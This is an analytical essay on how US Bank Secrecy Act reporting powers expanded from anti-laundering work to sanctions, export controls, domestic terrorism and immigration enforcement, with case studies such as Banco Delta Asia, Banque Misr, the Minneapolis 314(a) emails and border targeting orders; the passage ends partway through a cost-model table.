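Banks also began to see more of each payment. Foreign banks had often used "cover payments", in which one message went straight to the recipient's bank and named the customers, while a second moved the dollars through New York without naming them. In November 2009, after an earlier round of sanctions cases, the payments network SWIFT introduced a format that put the customers' names in the second message too. In 2016 New York's regulator issued a single rule that required the banks it supervised to run a monitoring programme for money laundering and a filter for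 names on OFAC's sanctions lists. The board or a senior officer has to certify both every year.

FinCEN now describes even Bank Secrecy Act failures in terms of national security. In October 2026 it fined Bank of America $1.2 billion for failing to "mitigate and report priority national security risks".

### How section 311 works

Section 311 of the PATRIOT Act lets Treasury act against a foreign bank through accounts at American banks, without first putting the foreign bank on OFAC's list. Treasury has delegated this power to FinCEN, whose *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Banque Misr UAE* (2026) sets out each step in its case against the Emirati branches of an Egyptian state bank.

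FinCEN begins by finding "reasonable grounds" to conclude that a foreign bank, a country, a type of account or a class of transactions is a "primary money laundering concern". It must consult the Secretary of State and the Attorney General, and for a bank it considers how much laundering goes through it, how much of its business is legitimate and whether action would help. FinCEN may rely on secret information, and it does not have to prove anything in court first. It then chooses among five special measures. American banks may have to:

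1. keep records of certain transactions and report them;
2. find out who really owns certain accounts that foreigners hold in the United States;
3. identify the foreign bank's customers who can draw directly on its American account;
4. identify the customers whose payments go through its ordinary correspondent account;
5. refuse to hold correspondent accounts for the target, or hold them only on conditions.

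The first four measures are about information, but FinCEN has mostly skipped them and used the fifth. In the Banque Misr case, it argued that more reporting would not work because the reports would list Iranian front companies under their own names and not reveal the real owners. It also said it already knew enough about the bank's customers. FinCEN did propose using the first measure to make financial firms report on cryptocurrency "mixing", which obscures where coins came from, but it withdrew the proposal in autumn 2026.

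When FinCEN chooses a measure under section 311, it must also consider the effect on "national security and foreign policy". Congress included that requirement in the original 2001 law.

The fifth measure can ruin a bank by taking away the dollar accounts it needs for international business. FinCEN's rules also require American banks to warn their foreign client banks not to pass the targeted bank's payments through their accounts. A client that does so may lose its own account, so other banks have good reason to refuse even the target's lawful business. The target's customers can then no longer pay for imports, and its depositors start to wonder whether they will get their money back.

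Most of this can happen before any rule takes effect. FinCEN proposed cutting off Banca Privada d'Andorra in March 2015 and withdrew the proposal the following February, according to FinCEN's *Special Measures for Jurisdictions, Financial Institutions, or International Transactions*. Andorra's authorities had taken over the bank within days of the proposal. Courts offer some protection. FBME, a bank that operated mainly in Cyprus, won a court order in 2015 suspending the ban against it, partly because FinCEN had not shown the bank enough of the evidence. FinCEN issued a new rule in 2016, and the same court upheld it the next year.

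### Banco Delta Asia

Treasury's early targets under section 311 were mostly places with poor controls. Treasury named Nauru and Ukraine in December 2002, and lifted the finding on Ukraine four months later after the Ukrainian government tightened its rules. The case that made section 311 famous involved a family-owned bank in Macau, a Chinese territory with its own laws and a large casino industry.

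The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Designates Banco Delta Asia as Primary Money Laundering Concern* (15 September 2005) accused the bank of serving North Korean agencies and front companies for more than twenty years. It said the bank handled most of North Korea's sales of precious metals and helped North Korean agents make secret cash deposits worth millions of dollars. The accusations included fairly serious ordinary crimes. According to Treasury's sources, senior staff accepted counterfeit American currency and agreed to put it into circulation. Treasury also said the bank had held a multi-million dollar account for a known drug trafficker.

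Customers queued outside Banco Delta Asia's headquarters and withdrew $133 million of its $390 million in deposits in six days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No more gambling on North Korea*. The Macau government took control of the bank and froze fifty North Korean accounts holding about $25 million. The day after the American announcement, Hong Kong's bank regulator, the HKMA, sent every bank it supervised a letter, *Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act* (2005), advising them to consider "appropriate actions". International banks largely shut Banco Delta Asia out of dollar business, according to a Reuters report in The Royal Gazette.

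Other banks also stopped serving North Koreans, which largely cut the country off from international trade. Nigel Cowie, a British banker who ran a small bank for foreigners in Pyongyang, told the Los Angeles Times that "a lot of legitimate business has been hurt". He said North Korean firms dealt almost entirely in cash because the country had so little credit, and that this could look like money laundering when it was not. David Green, an accountant in Macau, thought the Americans had picked a bank "that everybody could afford to lose".

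Treasury insisted that it meant to protect American banks and was not imposing sanctions on North Korea. North Korea didn't believe this and refused to return to talks on its nuclear weapons until the dispute was resolved. In October 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb. In an agreement on 13 February 2007, the United States promised to settle the matter of the frozen accounts within thirty days. In March, as The Washington Times (2007) reported, Treasury made its ban on the bank final, a step that officials expected would let Macau release the money.

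The money was then hard to move because banks were still afraid to handle it. American officials had frightened banks away from North Korea in a few days, but they needed months to persuade anyone to handle a payment they wanted made. The money reached North Korea in June, after the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank helped transfer it.

In *Financial Sanctions and North Korea*, McGlynn argues that the charges were political, noting that the final rule relied on the owners' "likelihood of recidivism" and the bank's possible future use for crime, not on any gap in Macau's regulations. That is a reasonable complaint about the final rule, since the owners no longer controlled the bank, but it doesn't show that the earlier charges were unfounded. The nuclear agreement is the best evidence that the case had become political, because American diplomats would have had little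 reason to promise a date for settling the matter of the accounts if it had been purely one for the police.

GAO's *USA Patriot Act* (2008) also reports more general objections from foreign officials, some of whom said that Washington had acted alone or given them too little information to act themselves. Justice Department officials worried that countries would stop helping American investigators if they thought the findings had no good basis. Treasury accepted that these concerns were real but still considered section 311 effective, because it isolated its targets and pushed some governments to tighten their laws.

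### Iran before 2020

Congress gave FinCEN a new reporting duty to help enforce sanctions against Iran, a much larger target. A 2010 law allowed Treasury to cut off foreign banks that did significant business with certain sanctioned Iranian banks, so Treasury needed to know which foreign banks did. FinCEN's *Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act of 2010 (“CISADA”) Reporting Requirements* (2011) proposed that American banks question the foreign banks holding accounts with them and report the answers. This is a clear case of purpose expansion, because FinCEN's network of reporting banks was now collecting information specifically for sanctions.

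In November 2011 FinCEN named the whole of Iran a primary money laundering concern. American banks were already barred from most dealings with Iran, so the finding was mainly a warning to foreign banks. FinCEN did not finalize the related ban until October 2019, in *Imposition of Fifth Special Measure Against the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019). The eight-year delay suggests that American banks did not urgently need the ban for their protection.

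### Keywords for export controls

Export controls restrict which goods and technologies firms may send abroad, and to whom. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most of them. Customs officers can inspect a crate, but its label may be false, and the goods are often sent on from their first destination. Banks can also see the payment for the goods.

On 28 June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FinCEN and BIS jointly asked banks to watch for Russian and Belarusian attempts to evade export controls. They asked banks to include the term "FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS" in any SAR about this, so that investigators could search for it. A second alert followed in May 2023. That November FinCEN and BIS announced another keyword, "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT", for evasion unrelated to the invasion. The agencies needed no new law or regulation for either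 keyword, because breaking export controls can be a crime and banks already had to report suspected crimes.

Few results have been published. In September 2023 FinCEN released an analysis of the SARs that followed the first alerts. JD Supra describes it as a study of Russian procurement, and Export Compliance Daily (2023) reports that it covered the goods evaders most wanted and the countries most often involved in the payments. The suspicious transactions came to nearly $1 billion. That total is a poor guide to how many reports led to a case, because one bank may report a large payment that turns out to be lawful and several banks may report the same payment. When the agencies announced the global keyword, they said BIS used SARs in its investigations but didn't say how many cases the Russian keyword had produced. Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS, promised "even more" investigations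 and additions to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive certain American goods.

BIS has also tied its rules to OFAC's list, so a name that Treasury adds for financial reasons can now stop a shipment of machine parts. Compliance Week reports that BIS extended its export restrictions to more of the people and firms that OFAC had sanctioned, as a "backstop" for dealings outside OFAC's reach, such as when one foreign company sells BIS-controlled goods to another.

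### Have banks been asked to report AI-chip smuggling?

FinCEN and BIS have asked banks to report suspected chip smuggling, but only in general terms. Their November 2023 announcement listed advanced semiconductors first among its examples of technologies BIS was prioritising, so a bank that suspects someone of smuggling AI chips to China already has a keyword to flag this in its SAR. FinCEN has not issued a separate alert on chips, as it has on several other subjects. The alerts it lists from March 2025 to May 2026 deal with Mexican cartels, transfers by people in the country illegally, fraud in Minnesota's child nutrition programmes and Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In late summer 2026 it issued an alert on Iran's efforts to obtain parts and equipment for its airlines. FinCEN could cover AI chips in a similar notice a few pages long.

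A bank would probably be only moderately good at spotting them. For example, a four-month-old Malaysian trading company with no website might pay $3 million to a server dealer in California. An American bank that handled both this payment and the one that funded it may also see that the money reached the company from Hong Kong two days earlier, which would be worth reporting. But the bank can't tell from the payments which chips are in the servers, whether they need an export licence or where the servers will go after Malaysia. BIS would have to get that information from the dealer, the shipper or an inspection. It would learn from the SAR which dealer to visit, and that may be all it needs from the bank.

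### The campaigns of 2026

On 24 August 2026 the U.S. Treasury began a campaign against Iran called Operation Economic Outcast. Its announcement, *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*, listed sanctions on nearly sixty people, companies and ships. Treasury also said it would give every country a deadline to shut down the Iranian business that American officials had identified there, and warned, "If they fail to act, Treasury will act." Four days later FinCEN proposed the section 311 ban on Banque Misr's Emirati branches. *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists that proposal separately from OFAC's measures.

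The Banque Misr case shows how closely the two systems now work together. Drawing on BSA reports, FinCEN had already identified about $9 billion in suspected Iranian "shadow banking" through American correspondent accounts in 2024. Shadow banking here means networks of exchange houses and front companies that move money for Iranians under sanctions. FinCEN found that 103 suspected front companies, some of them already sanctioned by OFAC, moved about $1.8 billion through the bank's Emirati branches between January 2024 and June 2026. It expected the ban to cost American banks very little, because most would only have to add the name to their existing screening and monitoring tools. It suggested using the software they use for OFAC's lists.

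FinCEN said it did not have a full picture of the bank's legitimate business. It assumed there was some but concluded that the risk outweighed it. FinCEN knew of no other country investigating the bank.

On 1 October Treasury sanctioned the A7 network, a Russian-linked payments system led by Ilan Shor, a convicted fraudster. A7 uses companies it calls sub-agents to disguise payments for people under sanctions as ordinary trade. FinCEN found that these sub-agents processed more than $17 billion between January 2025 and June 2026, according to a Treasury release carried by Newsroom America, *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026). A7 claimed to handle more than 2,000 transactions a day.

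Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, sanctioned the network as a transnational criminal organisation. At the same time, Treasury's FinCEN proposed to ban transfers involving the sub-agents and asked banks to report suspicious activity linked to them. FinCEN based the proposed ban on section 9714 of the Combating Russian Money Laundering Act, a newer power similar to section 311, under which it can block transfers of money as well as correspondent accounts. Congress wrote that law to address Russian laundering, but much of Treasury's announcement was about Iran.

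Later that autumn FinCEN cut off the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC Global as part of the Iran campaign. It also asked banks to report signs that the Iranian government was abusing religious charities, including by diverting tithes. Banks can't tell who ends up with a donation any better than they could when the 9/11 Commission's staff studied the problem, so those that want to avoid the next large fine may report or drop many innocent donors.

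### A tool against crime or of foreign policy?

Treasury defends combining these aims by arguing that launderers, sanctions evaders and smugglers use the same shell companies, and it has good examples. Feili, Minvur and Feisu, three Hong Kong companies that it sanctioned in August 2026, had sent money to a network that bought laser equipment and a missile-guidance instrument for Iranian customers. The three companies also moved money for Iranian exchange houses under sanctions. A7's sub-agents served Russian firms, Iran's central bank and ransomware gangs. The Cambodian group Huione, which FinCEN cut off under section 311 in 2025, laundered money for North Korean hackers and for gangs that cheated Americans with cryptocurrency scams, according to FinCEN's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*. A bank clerk who finds one of these companies can't know which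 kind of client is behind it, so a rule to report only some kinds of client would be unworkable.

So there is a strong case for letting the agencies share what they learn about shell companies. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about foreign policy, because sanctions evasion and money laundering overlap partly by legal definition. Deliberately breaking sanctions is a crime in the United States, so moving the proceeds can be money laundering. Many of BNP's payments for Sudan were legal in France, whereas counterfeiting dollars, which Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia of helping with, is a crime almost anywhere. When a president sanctions a new country, banks have to look for and report trade that was legal the day before, without a vote in Congress or any change to the BSA.

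The objection is strongest where officials use the threat of losing dollar accounts to bargain with a government, as they did with North Korea in 2007 and with Iran's trading partners in 2026. It is much weaker for A7, whose ransomware clients alone would make it a reasonable target. But both kinds of case rely on the same banks, files and software, and customers cannot tell which kind their records are used for. In its 2027 budget request, FinCEN includes promoting "national security through strategic use of financial authorities" in its mission. It received nearly 29 million BSA filings in fiscal year 2025, most of them probably about people with no connection to Iran, Russia or North Korea.

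## How did counterterrorism powers come to be used for immigration, protest and ordinary crime?

Before the September 11 attacks, the FBI had no quick way to learn which banks Khalid al-Mihdhar used. Section 314(a) of the PATRIOT Act now lets an investigator ask banks across the country about a named person all at once, without a warrant or a subpoena. Investigators have mostly used it against money launderers, which Congress allowed from the start. But emails made public in a criminal case against protesters in Minneapolis show that immigration investigators have used it too, while the government was extending several related powers to immigration, protest and fraud.

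### How a 314(a) search works

A county detective investigating money laundering may know a suspect's name and address but not where the suspect banks. The detective's agency can send FinCEN a request through the portal officers use to read BSA reports. The agency must certify that the investigation rests on credible evidence of terrorist financing or money laundering. In a laundering case, it must also certify that the matter is significant and that ordinary methods have failed, according to FinCEN's *Requirement for Information Sharing Between Government Agencies and Financial Institutions*. FinCEN approves all requests but leaves much of the checking to the requesting agency, and no judge reviews them.

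Every two weeks FinCEN posts the new names on a secure website, with any addresses and other details the agencies have supplied. About 12,700 financial institutions then have two weeks to look for accounts each person has held in the past year and any other transactions in the past six months. A bank replies only if it finds a match, by ticking a box beside the name.

The detective learns which banks have dealt with the suspect, but sees no balances or payments. FinCEN (2025) describes the result as "lead information only". To read the statements, the detective needs a subpoena or other legal process. This limit matters, but perhaps less than it seems to, because a list of someone's banks is useful in itself and, since *Miller*, the customer has had no Fourth Amendment ground for resisting the subpoena.

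The certification also limits only which searches an agency can run. Once the banks have answered, officials may use the answers for anything in the BSA's purpose clause, including tax and regulatory investigations. So an agency may use the results of a money laundering search in a tax case, even though it couldn't have run the search for that case.

When FinCEN asked for comments on the programme in autumn 2025, almost all the relevant replies supported it. Banks complained mainly that investigators supply too few identifying details, so common names produce false matches. One commenter wanted investigators to provide the same details that banks must collect from new customers under section 326. A member of the public thought the searches should require a warrant.

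At first, only federal law enforcement agencies could make requests. In February 2010, FinCEN changed its regulation to let state and local police and agencies of the European Union make them too, and to let FinCEN make them for itself or other parts of Treasury. This greatly increased the number of officials who could decide that a case qualified, but it was neither purpose expansion nor scope expansion, because the permitted aims and the banks' duties stayed the same.

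### Mostly money laundering

FinCEN processed 9,091 section 314(a) requests between late 2002 and 23 June 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026). Of these, 940 (about 10%) concerned terrorism and 8,151 (about 90%) concerned money laundering. These figures are poor evidence for the view, sometimes taken by critics, that section 314(a) is a terrorism power diverted to other crimes. Congress named both aims in the section, and investigators have far more laundering cases than terrorism cases.

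Even so, use has grown quickly. The total was 8,125 on 2 September 2025, so agencies made 966 requests in under ten months. That is more than three times the average rate since 2002, though the average doesn't show whether the rise began before 2025. Only 54 of the 966 requests concerned terrorism. The totals don't separate domestic terrorism from foreign, so outsiders can't tell how many of those 54 involved domestic political groups.

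"Money laundering" and "terrorist finance" also cover more than they seem to. Investigators can often describe a fraud or smuggling case as a laundering case too. Drug money was the BSA's main target in the 1980s, and officials can now call some of that kind of money terrorist finance, because the Trump administration designated several Mexican cartels as foreign terrorist organisations in early 2025.

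Congress passed no new statute for any of the steps that officials took in 2025 and 2026.

| Date | Step | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | Congress creates sections 314(a) and 314(b) | Statute |
| February 2010 | State, local and some foreign agencies may request searches | FinCEN regulation |
| January 2021 | The BSA's purpose clause covers intelligence work on domestic terrorism | Statute |
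| March 2025 | Certain businesses near the Mexican border must report cash transactions above $200 | FinCEN order |
| September 2025 | Treasury must trace the funding of political violence | Presidential memorandum |
| November 2025 | Banks and money transmitters should watch transfers abroad by unauthorised immigrants | FinCEN alert |
| January 2026 | Banks and money transmitters in two Minnesota counties must report transfers abroad | FinCEN order |
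| 2026 | Agents discuss a 314(a) search in emails from the Minneapolis protest case | The agency's own certification |
| May and June 2026 | Banks should consider certain customers' tax numbers as a possible sign of illegal employment | Executive order, then a FinCEN advisory |
| June 2026 | Banks may share suspicions of fraud under section 314(b) | FinCEN fact sheet |

### The domestic terrorism memorandum

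After the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, President Trump set out a strategy against political violence in the White House's *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), a memorandum known as NSPM-7. He cited two attempts on his life, the killing of a healthcare executive in 2024 and a rise of more than 1,000% in attacks on immigration officers. He argued that organised campaigns were behind the violence and that investigators should therefore pursue the people who paid for it as well as the attackers.

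He told Treasury to "examine financial flows", work with other agencies to trace illicit funding, and advise banks on filing SARs. The following month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likened Kirk's murder to "a domestic 9/11" and promised to "follow the money", as American Banker's *Banks weigh 'contradictory' orders on antifa, debanking* reported.

The memorandum gave Treasury no new powers, since Trump told it to act only as far as the law permitted, but existing law was already broad. Section 314(a) applies to people reasonably suspected of "terrorist acts", a phrase that doesn't mention foreign groups, and since 2021 the purpose clause has no longer been limited to international terrorism.

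Investigators plainly should look for anyone who pays for a murder, and they could do so long before NSPM-7. Critics object to how much else Trump told them to look for. His examples of "politically motivated terrorist acts" include trespass and civil disorder. He listed anti-capitalism and hostility towards people with traditional views on family and religion among the beliefs he thought the attackers shared. A bank can see possible signs of such beliefs in the causes a customer gives money to. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Version of "Domestic Terrorism" vs. the First Amendment* (2026) accuses the administration of using terrorism investigations to scare Americans out of exercising their right to free speech.

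The administration was also investigating banks for closing conservatives' accounts, which it called "debanking". Todd Baker, a fellow at Columbia University, told American Banker that the two policies contradicted each other, and that banks that dropped left-wing groups might face trouble under a later government. Carleton Goss, a former lawyer for the national bank regulator, suggested that banks search for customers with documented ties to antifa, the loose anti-fascist movement that Trump had just labelled a terrorist organisation. He thought that reviewing every non-profit would go too far. Poorvika Mehra, who helps charities with compliance problems, expected some banks to stop serving advocacy groups altogether, because that takes less effort than judging them one by one.

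### The Minneapolis emails

By early 2026 the government had sent about 3,000 immigration agents to Minnesota, where they shot and killed two American citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti. In February Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), opened an inquiry, Operation Puppet Master, into the "funding sources" of groups that HSI held responsible for organising mass protests in Minneapolis. Prosecutors later charged fifteen people with conspiring to impede law enforcement and described them as part of an antifa conspiracy.

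Kevin Riach, a lawyer for one of the fifteen, obtained HSI emails from the government during the case and released them. Talking Points Memo, a news site, reported that in the emails, HSI agents in Los Angeles discuss a 314(a) request and receive matches from banks. "Quite a few more responses attached," one agent wrote. A case number in the emails also appears in a document FinCEN published, where it is listed with a search for 29 subjects. FinCEN estimates that an average request names about five.

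The emails don't show whose names HSI submitted, which could have been those of the defendants, unions, charities or other people entirely. They also don't show what investigators later obtained from the banks that found matches, or whether HSI certified the request as a terrorism matter. It may have, since HSI described the inquiry in one report as "involving protest domestic terrorist financing". One former prosecutor told Talking Points Memo that the government now knows where everybody in the alleged conspiracy banks. That is possible, but it goes well beyond the evidence in the emails.

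HSI was entitled to search if it had credible evidence that someone was financing violence, but not if it knew only that someone was paying for placards and buses. Either way, no court would have examined the evidence before the banks replied. The public learned of this search because prosecutors brought charges and had to give documents to the defence. A search that leads to no charges would normally stay secret.

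### Banks and unauthorised workers

In November 2025 FinCEN issued an alert about money that people in the country illegally send abroad. On 19 May 2026 Trump issued an executive order about their bank accounts and jobs, *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (White House, 2026). He argued that criminals use small transfers abroad to finance terrorism and trafficking, that employers of unauthorised workers often evade payroll tax, and that borrowers who may be deported are a credit risk.

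The administration had reportedly considered making banks check every customer's citizenship. Trump did not require this, as the law firm Cooley noted in *White House Issues Executive Orders Targeting Financial System Integrity, Fintech Innovation*. He ordered Treasury to send banks a list of warning signs within sixty days and to propose changes to BSA regulations within ninety. The changes were to ensure that a bank with other grounds for concern could ask about a customer's immigration status and permission to work.

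Anthony (2026), in *Banks Are Not Immigration Enforcement, Mr. President*, took the order to mean that banks must report people they suspect of being in the country illegally. The order's wording is a little narrower. Most of its categories of "suspicious activity" concern tax evasion, shell companies and forced labour, but one covers anyone without verified lawful status who uses an individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN) to open an account or borrow money. The IRS issues ITINs to people who can't get a Social Security number, so that they can pay tax.

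FinCEN (2026) and three bank regulators issued the list on 5 June. They concentrated on employers who pay workers off the books through shell companies, which FinCEN had described in August 2023 as a problem of payroll tax and insurance fraud in the building trade. Many of the warning signs came from that earlier notice, and banks were to look for much the same payments as before. But the agencies now presented the reports as part of an effort to deport people who live and work in the country unlawfully, which makes this a very clear case of purpose expansion. They also gave banks the number of ICE's tip line and encouraged them to use it to report employers.

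FinCEN's leading example is a serious crime that cost the government more than $38 million. Two Honduran nationals ran shell companies that cashed about $89 million in cheques for building subcontractors, who used the cash to pay workers without deducting tax. The case supports asking banks to report off-the-books payrolls, as FinCEN had done since 2023, but it is a much weaker reason to scrutinize the workers' own accounts.

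Some of the warning signs do concern workers, such as a person in farming, construction or a similar industry who opens an account with an ITIN and does little with it except send money abroad. That would fit a roofer who pays American taxes and supports parents in Honduras. FinCEN cautioned that no single sign makes a customer suspicious and that the list did not change banks' legal duties. But the regulators who signed the advisory also inspect banks, so a compliance officer has little to gain by ignoring it. Compliance Alliance's *FinCEN Advisory Raises Screening, Fair Banking Concerns*, written for bank compliance staff, describes the fear that banks would become "immigration-adjacent screeners". Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, has introduced a bill to keep citizenship checks out of the reporting system.

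### Reporting orders at the border and in Minnesota

The power to issue geographic targeting orders, which impose extra reporting in one area, existed before 2001. FinCEN's director needs "reasonable grounds" to think an order is necessary for the BSA's purposes. Each order lasts up to 180 days, and FinCEN can renew it.

In March 2025, FinCEN ordered cheque cashers, money transmitters and similar businesses in thirty ZIP codes in California and Texas to report cash transactions, with a threshold of $200. It wanted to follow cartels' money, which makes the order an example of scope expansion. The replacement order that September set the threshold at $1,000, according to Orrick's *Ninth Circuit affirms preliminary injunction of FinCEN’s reporting order for businesses* (2026).

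On 13 July 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the California injunction by two votes to one. Judge Lucy Koh found that Novedades y Servicios, a small firm, was likely to suffer irreparable harm from the paperwork and from losing customers who disliked the reports (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). Judge Kenneth Lee dissented because he thought the firm had not given enough financial detail. According to McDermott's *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO* (2026), the majority reasoned that FinCEN had probably issued a general rule, so it should have published a proposal and invited comments first.

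FinCEN could still adopt the same rule after hearing the comments. But the requirement to hear them is a useful protection, since a large number of hostile comments defeated the "Know Your Customer" rule in 1999. The judges declined to decide whether the order violated the Fourth Amendment. Papers, Please! (2026), a civil-liberties site, complained that the courts had considered only the rights of the businesses, not those of the customers named in the reports. The Supreme Court left much the same question open in *Shultz* in 1974.

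A second appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, heard the Texas businesses' case in November 2025. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Grilled on Reporting Order Targeting Border Businesses* (2025) reported that Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod suggested FinCEN's choice of places was "random", because it had left out ZIP codes five minutes away. The court had not ruled by September 2026. By then, district judges in San Antonio and El Paso had halted the order for the firms that sued, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), which represents them. The institute complained that FinCEN was still insisting on "mass financial surveillance" wherever no appeals court had ruled.

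In December 2025 Treasury Secretary Bessent announced that FinCEN was also using automated analysis to search reports it already held, including more than a million CTRs and 87,000 SARs, for enforcement leads. By then it had sent notices of investigation to six money services businesses, according to American Banker's *Banks effectively deputized in Trump's immigration fight*.

In January 2026 FinCEN used a geographic targeting order against benefits fraud in Minnesota. *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements on Certain Financial Institutions* (2026) renewed it in August until 6 February 2027. When the laundry owner in the earlier example wired $40,000 abroad in 2001, the bank kept the basic record of the transfer in its own files. A bank in Minneapolis or St Paul must now send FinCEN that record for most customers' transfers abroad of $3,000 or more,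 even if nothing looks suspicious. It must add the recipient's date of birth, telephone number and email address, and state whether any of the money came from a government contract or benefit programme. Listed companies and some other customers are exempt, so the order falls mainly on families and smaller businesses.

U.S. Treasury's *Renews Order Requiring Enhanced Reporting When Money is Transferred Outside* justifies the enhanced reporting by the scale of the fraud. Criminals took perhaps billions of dollars meant for hungry, homeless or disabled people and sent part of it abroad. One child nutrition scandal alone involved about $300 million. Bessent said Trump wanted to take the Minnesota model to "every corner of the country".

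American Banker links the order to Trump's campaign against immigration, noting that it coincided with the surge of agents into Minnesota and that Bessent had spoken of "Somali fraud rings". Faegre Drinker's *FinCEN Narrows Minnesota Geographic Targeting Order* warns business customers that they may face extra questions and delayed payments. Since banks have to ask where the money came from, FinCEN could have required reports only when a customer admits to sending public funds. But fraudsters would lie, and the order lets banks accept the customer's word unless they have reason to doubt it, so there is a case for requiring reports whatever the customer says. As a result, though, people who had nothing to do with any government programme now have their relatives' birth dates in a federal database.

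### Letting banks compare notes on fraud

Section 314(b) lets a bank that registers with FinCEN tell another bank about a customer it suspects, and protects it from lawsuits for doing so. Congress wrote this protection for suspected terrorism and money laundering. On 12 June 2026, FinCEN said in a fact sheet that the protection also covers suspected fraud.

FinCEN reasons that fraud is one of the crimes whose proceeds people launder, so a bank that suspects fraud can share information with other banks without first finding laundered money. Banks may exchange payment records, security camera footage, internet addresses and warning signs such as logins to one account from distant places. They still cannot share a SAR or reveal that one exists, and they may use what they learn only against laundering and the crimes behind it. According to American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real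 time, Fincen says*, consumers reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025. A scammer often moves a victim's money through an account at another bank, so neither bank alone can see the whole scheme.

Banks welcomed this step, and fraud victims could benefit from it. It may be a smaller change than Treasury suggested. Daniel Stipano, a lawyer who spent more than thirty years at the national bank regulator, called it "largely consistent" with FinCEN's earlier view. He also warned that no court has tested the protection, so a customer who loses an account over a mistaken suspicion might still sue and win. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, wants Congress to write fraud into the statute because a later administration could easily withdraw the fact sheet.

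## Why did the purposes keep widening?

By the summer of 2026, officials were using a law that Congress had written against tax evasion and organised crime to look for terrorists, sanctions evaders, smugglers and employers of unauthorised workers. A broadly worded statute, a shared database and a series of emergencies all helped widen its uses. The most important reason was probably that banks had built most of the reporting system and were paying to run it, so each new use cost the government very little and did not have to achieve much to be worthwhile.

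### What function creep means

In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defines function creep as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. Each step looks like a small extension of the last, but together the steps change what the system is for. Function creep worries people partly because nobody acknowledged how big the change was, so nobody discussed it properly.

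Koops relates function creep to several older ideas. A ratchet effect makes a policy easy to extend and hard to reverse. In a policy spillover, a measure from one field spreads to a neighbouring one. Incrementalism means making policy in small steps, and reverse adaptation means adjusting aims to suit the tools already available.

Koops's word "imperceptibly" fits only part of the Bank Secrecy Act's history. It describes the 2021 amendment that let intelligence analysts study domestic terrorism, which Congress made largely by deleting the word "international", but not the PATRIOT Act, which senators debated in public, or the immigration order, which President Trump announced from the White House. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society, also criticises Koops's definition, arguing that repurposing is the normal way such systems work and that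 people wrongly treat function creep as an exception. Fifty years of bank reporting support the essay's view, but that view doesn't explain why a particular use arrived when it did.

### Laws, emergencies and a shared database

| New use | Did the purpose clause already allow it? | Did FinCEN exist? | Was there an emergency? | Did Congress pass a law for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug money, 1979–1986 | Yes | No | Growing alarm about drugs | Yes, in 1986 |
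| Intelligence on international terrorism, 2001 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Questions to foreign banks about Iran, 2011 | A separate law did | Yes | No single event | Yes, in 2010 |
| Intelligence on domestic terrorism, 2021 | No | Yes | No single event | Yes |
| Export controls, 2022–2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes for Russia, no for the worldwide keyword | No |
| Immigration enforcement, 2025–2026 | Yes, for the tax and fraud crimes involved | Yes | No single event | No |

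The purpose clause let officials pursue drug dealers, smugglers and off-the-books employers without asking Congress, because all of them break criminal or tax law. But Congress rewrote the clause when it hindered intelligence work, so a narrower clause would probably not have stopped the expansion to terrorism in 2001. It might well have stopped the export-control keywords and the immigration advisory, or at least forced officials to ask Congress for a vote.

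Emergencies explain the expansion in 2001 much better than they explain what followed. Most of Title III had already been proposed before the September 11 attacks but lacked the votes to pass. The amendment on domestic terrorism, however, became law on 1 January 2021, five days before rioters attacked the Capitol. FinCEN opened section 314(a) to state and local police in 2010 and extended section 314(b) to fraud in 2026, without any comparable shock. An emergency helps most when officials need a majority in Congress, and they did not need one for many of the later steps.

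The database appears in every row after the first. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 464 federal, state and local agencies can search it, and users ran more than 63.9 million searches that year. Only about 2.5 million of these went through FinCEN's own search tool. The rest came from a few federal agencies that have the data in their own systems, and many were probably automatic checks. Nine agencies had agreements to hold the data this way in March 2023, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). They can combine the reports with their own records and must log who looks at them, but FinCEN doesn't track how they use the data they download. The FBI told GAO that its software examines every report, and that a monthly search emails agents when a suspect in an open case turns up.

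Many of these agencies also have several missions. IRS Criminal Investigation opened 1,380 tax investigations and 1,412 investigations into other crimes in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. In May 2025 it began lending agents to ICE to help with arrests and deportations. An agency that got access to bank reports for tax cases keeps that access when a president gives it other work, though the lending doesn't prove that those agents used the reports for ICE.

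FinCEN does screen applications for access. GAO found that it rejected about 39% of the 103 it received from 2015 to 2018, and that it inspects agencies and monitors their searches for irregular use. These checks can catch an officer looking up a neighbour, but they do much less to prevent searches for a new official purpose, because the clause is so broad that it authorises most official purposes.

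### Why a later purpose is cheaper than the first

A simple model shows why an existing reporting system attracts new uses. Suppose the system costs F to build, and each purpose it serves costs a further c for analysts, software and training. The first purpose must be worth more than F + c to justify building the system. Once the government has spent F, a later purpose only has to be worth more than c.

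Let F be 100 and c be 2, and suppose there are four possible purposes.

| Purpose | Value | Value minus cost if the system must be built for it | Value minus cost once the system exists | Does the government pursue it? |
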